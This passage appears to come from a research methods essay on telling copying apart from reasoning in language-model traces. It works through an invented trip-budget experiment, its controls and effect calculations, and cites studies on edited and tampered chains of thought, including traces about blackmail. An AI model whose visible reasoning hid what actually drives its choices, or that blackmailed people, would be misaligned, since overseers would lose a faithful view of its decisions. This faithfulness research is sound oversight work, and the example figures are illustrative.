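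Saha Roy also found that some of the important heads attended mostly to the relevant part of the code list, and others to the reasoning text. When the model chose between similar codes, one head gave 33% of its attention to earlier mentions of the rival code, compared with 2% for random heads. Blocking that attention removed the head's whole effect on the choice, while blocking attention to comparable text had no effect. However, the model made these choices inside the trace, and Saha Roy did not compare reasons with a draft.

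For essays, it would be safer to block attention to a passage in every head than to disable a few supposed copying heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that the ability to copy is spread across nearly all heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used this kind of blocking to hide one sentence of a trace at a time from all later tokens.

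It also matters which later tokens lose access to the reasons. If only the essay's tokens do, the reasons can still affect the essay through the draft, because the model had access to them when it computed the draft's activations. The first row of the table would then look the same whether or not the reasons influenced the draft. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter would have to repeat the test at the points in the draft where the model makes its choices.

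Those points may be hard to find. In 36% of the first-letter decisions Saha Roy studied, the model could already name the right group of codes when interrupted during the preceding reasoning, typically seven tokens before it wrote the letter. A model may settle on an essay's thesis much earlier, perhaps before the first sentence of the draft, so measuring attention only at the word "should" could miss the reasons that led to it.

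## How to test for copying and for reasoning separately

An experimenter can separate copying from reasoning by rewriting the trace, without looking inside the model. The experimenter changes the reasons and the draft independently, then lets the model write a new draft from each version of the reasons. In the nearest published design, Garcia crossed the steps with the answer line, but the model never wrote a new answer line after the changed steps. The results in the example below are invented, since nobody seems to have published real ones.

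### A trip on a budget

A plan makes a better first test than an essay because simple arithmetic determines which choice the reasons support. Suppose a user asks for a three-day trip costing at most 300 euros and would like a hotel if the budget allows, or otherwise a hostel. The prompt gives no prices. The model's trace contains these passages:

| Part of the trace | Text | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
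| Costs | "Hotel: two nights at 80 euros, so 160. Food, transport and tickets: 100. Total: 260. A hostel bed would be 40 a night." | Reasons |
| Decision | "That's within budget, so book the hotel." | Reasons |
| Draft | "Day 1: Arrive by noon and check in at the hotel near the station. Walk to the old town…" | Draft text |

If the hotel cost 140 euros a night, two nights would come to 280 and the whole trip to 380. The plan should then switch to the hostel, which brings the total down to 180.

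The example works only because the prompt contains no prices. If it included them, the model could get the original price from the prompt, and an edited trace would contradict the user. The draft doesn't mention prices either, so changing the reasons doesn't make any of its sentences false, although its choice may no longer make sense.

### Six versions of the trace

The experimenter starts by labelling each sentence of the trace as a reason or draft text, without looking at the final plan. A judge model can do this for many traces, but people should check a sample. When Zaman and Srivastava used a judge to decide whether traces mentioned a hint, it agreed with their annotations 80% of the time, and telling reasons from draft text may be harder.

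The experimenter then prepares six versions:

1. the original costs with the hotel draft
2. the edited costs with the hotel draft
3. the original costs with a hostel draft
4. the edited costs with a hostel draft
5. the original costs with no draft
6. the edited costs with no draft

The edit raises the costs from 80 to 140, from 160 to 280 and from 260 to 380. The hostel and hotel drafts differ only in the lines about where to stay, so both contain the same sights in the same order.

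All six versions leave out the sentence "That's within budget, so book the hotel" because it would contradict the edited costs. Changing it to "book the hostel" would be worse, because the model could then follow that sentence without using the costs, much as models may have followed the instruction to leave Einstein off a list.

In versions with a draft, the experimenter closes the trace right after the draft, and the model immediately writes the final plan. In versions without a draft, the trace stays open, so the model continues from the costs, makes its own decision, normally writes a new draft, and then writes the final plan. The experimenter samples many plans from each version with the same settings.

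Experiments on other tasks suggest that both the fixed and the open versions are worth running. In the corruption tests by Swaroop and colleagues, a Qwen3-4B model tuned only for accuracy averaged 0.30 on GSM8K when the later steps were fixed and 0.59 when the model wrote new ones. For Mistral-7B on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, the score was higher with fixed steps (2.05) than with new ones (1.04). Writing new steps allows a change to affect more of the text, but it also gives the model a chance to recover, so neither score can replace the other.

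*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) also edits one text at a time, in a model that reads an instruction, writes its reasoning and then controls a robot. Swapping one object for another in the instruction made the robot fail more often, and supplying correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. Making the same swap in the reasoning, with a correct instruction, lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. The reasoning affected the robot's actions in both cases, but by different amounts, which one edit alone would not have shown.

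### Working out the effects

The table gives the share of final plans that book the hostel. All the figures are invented.

| | Original costs (hotel at 80 euros) | Edited costs (hotel at 140 euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel draft | 4% | 8% |
| Hostel draft | 93% | 97% |
| New draft | 5% | 81% |

Let *H*(price, draft) be the share of hostel plans for a given combination. The effect of the draft is the increase when the hostel draft replaces the hotel draft, averaged over the two prices:

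$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(80,\text{hostel}) - H(80,\text{hotel}) + H(140,\text{hostel}) - H(140,\text{hotel})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(93-4) + (97-8)\big] = 89$$

The effect of the reasons with the draft fixed is the increase when the price goes up, averaged over the two drafts:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(140,\text{hotel}) - H(80,\text{hotel}) + H(140,\text{hostel}) - H(80,\text{hostel})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(8-4) + (97-93)\big] = 4$$

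The effect of the reasons through a new draft is the same increase when the model writes the draft itself:

$$H(140,\text{new}) - H(80,\text{new}) = 81 - 5 = 76$$

Changing the draft changes the model's choice by 89 percentage points. Changing the reasons changes it by only 4 points when a finished draft follows them, but by 76 when the model has to write a new draft. So the model copies its choice of accommodation from the draft, and its reasoning about the costs largely determines what it writes in the draft.

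The 76 points include any direct influence of the costs on the final plan as well as their influence through the draft. If the model treats its own drafts like the supplied ones, the table also predicts how many new drafts should choose the hostel. Let *d* be that share in percent. With the edited costs, a plan books the hostel 8% of the time after a hotel draft and 97% after a hostel draft, so

$$8 + 0.89\,d = 81, \qquad d \approx 82$$

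The same calculation for the original costs gives *d* ≈ 1. The increase of about 81 points in hostel drafts, multiplied by 0.89, accounts for 72 of the 76 points, and the other 4 are the direct effect. The experimenter can check that increase by reading the new drafts. If only half of them chose the hostel after the edited costs, then either the model treats its own drafts differently from the supplied ones, or its final choice depends on something else it wrote after the costs.

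### If the new drafts ignore the price

Now suppose we change one figure in the table, so that only 9% of plans book the hostel after edited costs and a new draft, instead of 81%. The effect of the draft is still 89 points, and the effect of the reasons with the draft fixed is still 4. But the effect of the reasons through a new draft falls to 9 − 5 = 4 points.

The model still copies its choice from the draft, but the price has almost no influence on what it drafts. It writes or reads a total of 380 euros, then plans a hotel stay even though the budget is 300. A truncation test would miss the difference, as with the two high street traces that contained a draft.

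Even then, the result applies only to the reason the experimenter edited. The model might ignore the price of a room but respond to a note that the hotel is closed for repairs. It might also have missed the conflict with the budget, which would be a reasoning error rather than evidence that it never uses its reasons. The new drafts may help distinguish these cases. If a draft gives the total as 380 euros and then includes an apology for exceeding the budget, the model has used the figure, even though its choice is the same.

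### Scoring decisions and wording

The choice of accommodation is easy to score, because a program or a judge can check where the traveller sleeps. Some plans will hedge, for example by suggesting the hotel "or the hostel if prices are high". These need their own category, because forcing them into one of the two main ones could create an effect or hide one.

It helps to score at least one other decision that the price shouldn't affect, such as which museum the traveller visits on the second day. If editing the costs changes the museum as often as the accommodation, the edit has probably just disrupted the plan. Supplying a draft with a different museum should still change the museum in the model's answer, since copying would apply to the whole draft.

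To measure wording, the experimenter can use the excess overlap between each plan and its own draft, with drafts from other traces as the baseline. This score answers a different question from the one about accommodation:

- **Large draft effect, high overlap:** the model reuses the draft's choice along with much of its wording.
- **Large draft effect, low overlap:** the model keeps the choice but describes it in new words, which may be paraphrase or a plan written afresh around the same decision.
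- **Small draft effect, high overlap:** the model changes the accommodation where the costs require it and copies most of the other sentences.

The last case is quite plausible for a 300-word plan in which only two or three sentences mention where to sleep. The plan's wording would make it look like a copy, even though the model made the main decision again.

### Controls

Each of the following controls rules out a different mistake.

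| Control | In the trip example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Ask for the plan without a trace | Crediting the trace with a choice that the prompt alone produces |
| Unrelated text of matched length | Replace the draft with an equally long passage of general travel advice | Mistaking the effect of extra text for the effect of the draft |
| Paraphrased draft | Reword the hotel draft but keep all its choices | Mistaking a reaction to wording for use of the draft's content |
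| Harmless edit | Raise the hotel price to 90 euros, for a total of 280 | Mistaking a reaction to any edit for use of the price |
| Moved draft | Put the draft before the costs | Mistaking the effect of coming last for the effect of the draft itself |
| Repeated sampling | Sample many plans from the unchanged trace | Mistaking ordinary variation for an effect |

The harmless edit matters most for any claim about reasoning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence without changing the gender, the answer changed in 14.1%, so the first result doesn't show a gender bias by itself. They point out that no edit changes only one thing. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the patient's gender and the wording, and a model may react to either.

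To correct for this, they compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. When they applied this to an earlier medical study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect beyond that of the paraphrase. The comparison still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it doesn't erase every effect.

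In the trip example, a hotel price of 90 euros is a better comparison than a paraphrase, because it changes the same figures without exceeding the budget. If 6% of plans with new drafts book the hostel at 90 euros and 81% at 140, the difference is hard to explain as a reaction to edited numbers. The experimenter can also try prices on either side of 100 euros, where the trip costs exactly 300. The trace should then stop after the individual prices, so that the model has to work out the total. A model that calculates should mostly choose the hotel at 95 euros and the hostel at 105. A model that only reacts to expensive-looking prices would not be expected to switch there. Raising the other costs to 160 euros, with the hotel still at 80, should have the same effect as a higher room price, because the total is then 320.

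The tool that makes an edit can also introduce unwanted changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) checked for this by using an image editor to reproduce pictures without changing their content. Some of the results still contained detectable differences, for instance around a blue curtain. If a language model edits the costs, the experimenter should therefore also instruct it to rewrite them without changing their meaning, and test that version too.

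Experiments on image generators show why the other text controls are necessary. When Xu and colleagues reworded a plan without changing its meaning, the share of images with the stated colour fell by 37 percentage points in T2I-R1 and by 10 in BAGEL. T2I-R1 had also reacted more strongly than BAGEL to an edited colour, so some of that reaction may have been to the change in wording. Unrelated text can't replace the prompt-only control, because it can also affect the images. On prompts that BAGEL already drew well without a think block, adding unrelated photographic advice lowered the score by 0.15 on the two-point scale.

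Xu and colleagues moved the sentences with the relevant details to the end of the plan, after 71 words of standard text, and this had opposite effects in two of the systems. In SDXL, the share of images with the right colour fell from 67% to 20%, about the same as when the plan left out colour, because the generator could no longer process those sentences. In BAGEL, which can process a long plan, the share rose from 80% to 95%. Garcia found that a wrong answer had much less influence in a header than at the end of a solution. A draft might also have less influence if it came before the costs, in which case position would account for part of the 89-point effect.

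The number of samples determines how small an effect the experiment can detect. With 100 independent plans per version, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point effect would run from about −0.5 to 8.5 points, so the effect might be zero. With 400 plans per version, it would run from about 2 to 6 points. The 76-point effect would be clear even with 100 plans per version, with an interval of 67 to 85 points.

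These intervals cover only one trace for one request. To support a general claim, the experimenter should repeat the test with many requests and compare the versions within each request. Yang and colleagues recommend such paired comparisons and, where possible, comparing probabilities instead of counting changed answers.

### Drafts that give away the reasons

The reasons and the draft may not be separate. A draft could easily say "check in at the hotel (80 euros a night)". Keeping that draft the same would also keep the price the same, so we would underestimate the effect of the reasons. Replacing the draft would change the price as well as the choice, so we would overestimate the effect of the draft.

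The experimenter can delete the prices from both drafts, then check for other clues by having another model read each draft alone and guess whether the hotel cost 80 or 140 euros. If the model guesses no better than chance, the draft doesn't reveal the price. The work on leakage used a similar test, in which a simulator guessed answers from explanations.

It will probably do better than chance, though, because the choice itself is a clue. A traveller who prefers hotels but stays in a hostel presumably found the hotels too expensive. The model might follow the hostel draft because it infers that the choice had a good reason, and editing can't remove that clue without removing the choice. The 89-point effect therefore shows that the draft determines the decision, but not that the model copies it unthinkingly. The comparison between new drafts doesn't have this problem, since neither version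 contains an old draft that could reveal anything.

### Edited text that looks foreign

A model might also disregard an edited passage because the passage isn't something it would have written. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into traces about blackmail and found that they had less effect than resampled ones. Sentences that the same model had written in other traces had no more effect than the handwritten ones, and left the next part of the trace unaffected in 27.6% of cases. Using the model's own words is therefore not enough if they come from a different context.

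However, models are not very good at noticing such changes. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces in their tests and warned four open models that the traces might have been changed. Accuracy was usually only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so. Even when the last half of a trace was missing, most results on science and general knowledge questions were no better than chance. In early tests without a warning, the models also did no better than chance.

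The models noticed some changes more than others. When Napa and colleagues told them that a trace contained one altered step and asked where it was, they located a paraphrased or deleted step in only a few percent of cases, but an inserted step unrelated to the problem in 42.5% to 89.5%. In a related test, they did far worse at detecting an inserted step that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the preceding text. A changed hotel price also stays on the subject, so it should be much less conspicuous than a sentence about something else.

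Asking a model about changes can give misleading results. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to answer yes to such questions, and examines their unprompted reactions instead. Napa and colleagues limited this problem by leaving half the traces unaltered, so a model that always said yes would score only 50%. For the trip, the experimenter could search the final plans for remarks such as "the price above seems wrong".

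The best reply to the objection is to have the model write the edited costs itself. The prompt gives no prices, so the model has to guess them, and its guesses will vary between samples. The experimenter can sample the trace many times, stopping after the costs, and keep the samples in which the model reached a total above 300 euros. The model will then have written all the text in these traces. But they may also differ in other ways, because a model that guesses 140 euros may also have assumed a more fashionable district or a busier season. The edited traces don't have that problem, so agreement between the two methods would be much more convincing than either result alone.

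Another approach is to change the model instead of the trace. Zaman and Srivastava trained models to forget one reasoning step, then checked whether the answer given without a trace changed. They did this for traces that didn't mention a hint, and also tried replacing the same traces with three dots. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test by forgetting contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Compared with Llama, gemma-3-4b-it responded more to the dots and less to the forgetting. Forgetting can show what a model relies on internally, but it can't measure copying from a draft, because the model answers without a trace.

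These replies leave some doubt, because a model may react to an odd passage without being able to report it. Napa and colleagues also tested multiple-choice and mathematics questions, which have no draft to alter.

### Contradictions and repairs

Two of the six versions contain a contradiction. With the edited costs and the hotel draft, the plan exceeds the budget. With the original costs and the hostel draft, the traveller stays in a hostel despite being able to afford the hotel. A model could respond to the contradiction by changing the accommodation, disputing the price, or saving money elsewhere, such as by cutting the trip to one night.

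These repairs are informative as long as the experimenter records them separately. If the model switches to the hostel because the hotel is too expensive, it has followed the reasons rather than the draft. If it restores the price of 80 euros, it has undone the edit, so the result can't show what it would do if it used the new price. The final plan alone may not reveal a silent correction, such as the one in Han and colleagues' published sample responses.

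An average effect can hide how the model reacted to the edit in individual traces. Swaroop and colleagues found that when the effect was below 0.5 on their scale, the model had typically ignored the altered step or corrected it, and when the effect was above 8, the trace was typically incoherent. A very large effect can therefore mean that the edit broke the trace, so the experimenter should read some traces at both extremes.

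Choosing an imaginary hotel, or a town where prices vary widely, makes it harder for the model to use its own knowledge to reject 140 euros. The versions with new drafts also contain no contradiction between the costs and the draft unless the model creates one. The fixed-draft versions must contain one, because we can separate the influence of the reasons from that of the draft only when the two disagree. If such disagreement almost never occurs in a model's own traces, the model may treat it as a special case, so the 4-point effect may not describe how it normally uses its reasons.

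### Mixed passages and missing drafts

Real traces don't always separate cost calculations from the draft itinerary. A model might write, "Day 1: check in at the hotel, which is 80 a night, so that leaves 140 for the rest; then the old town." This sentence does both, so labeling it as only one could change the test's result.

The experimenter can label sentences that both give a reason and draft the answer as mixed, then run the test twice, treating them once as reasons and once as draft text. If the conclusions agree, the labels don't matter much. If they differ, the experimenter should report a range. The experimenter can also ask the model to weigh the tradeoffs before it drafts anything. This makes reasons easier to tell apart from draft text, but a model that follows the instruction may use its reasons more than it usually would. If every sentence in a trace both decides and drafts,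 there may be no separate effects of copying and reasoning to measure.

Removing a draft also changes the task. A model that was about to polish a finished plan now has to write one, which gives it more room to reason. The comparison therefore has to be between two versions that both lack the draft. The extra writing then affects both the 5% and the 81%, so it can't explain the difference between them on its own. Removing the draft by itself hardly changed the choice, since the original costs gave almost the same result with a new draft (5%) as with the old one (4%).

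Some models may skip the new draft and go straight to the final plan. The experimenter should report how often this happens and analyse those cases separately, because they show the model using the reasons directly.

The reverse experiment adds a draft to traces that never had one. Garcia did this with short answers, using the 60 synthetic problems whose solutions don't state a result. Adding a correct answer line raised accuracy from 16.7% to 56.7%. When he added a wrong one, the model followed it in 61.7% of cases. If adding a draft to a trip trace has about the same effect as swapping one draft for another, the gap left by a deleted draft is unlikely to explain the result.

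None of this can show why the model wrote the particular draft in the original trace. The test estimates how new drafts respond to the costs, and the original draft was a single sample from the same process. If the new drafts nearly always choose the hotel at 80 euros and the hostel at 140, the original choice probably depended on the price too. If the rates are 40% and 60%, the price has some influence on average, but the test can't show whether it decided the original choice.

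### Models with hidden traces

Outside researchers mostly can't run this test on closed models. Hao and colleagues excluded them because the models' reasoning is not public, and Napa and colleagues excluded them because the developers' interfaces don't accept a prewritten trace. A summary of the trace wouldn't be enough, since it may leave out the draft.

An outsider can still ask a closed model to write the trip's costs and a draft plan in the visible reply, then edit both and send them back with a request for the final plan. This would show how the model treats a draft from a user. But the model would receive the draft as part of a prompt and could reconsider the whole trip in a hidden trace before answering, so it might treat its own drafts very differently.

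### What each pattern of results allows

In the table below, an effect is large if it clearly exceeds both ordinary variation and the effects of the relevant controls, such as the harmless edit to the reasons and the paraphrase of the draft. All effects are on a decision, not on wording.

| Effect of the draft | Effect of the reasons, draft fixed | Effect of the reasons, new draft | Permitted conclusion |
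|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Large | The model takes the decision from the draft, and the edited reasons influence what it drafts |
| Large | Small | Small | The model takes the decision from the draft, with no sign that the edited reasons influence it; other reasons might |
| Large | Large | Large | The model uses the draft but also responds to the reasons while writing the output |
| Small | Large | Large | The model decides from the reasons even when it has a draft; it may still copy the draft's wording |
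| Small | Small | Large | The reasons matter when the model can continue its trace, but the supplied drafts don't explain how; check the new text for a stated decision |
| Small | Small | Small | Neither text appears to affect this decision; compare the prompt-only result |
| Large or small | Large | Small | The model may be reacting to the conflict between reasons and draft; read the outputs before drawing a conclusion |
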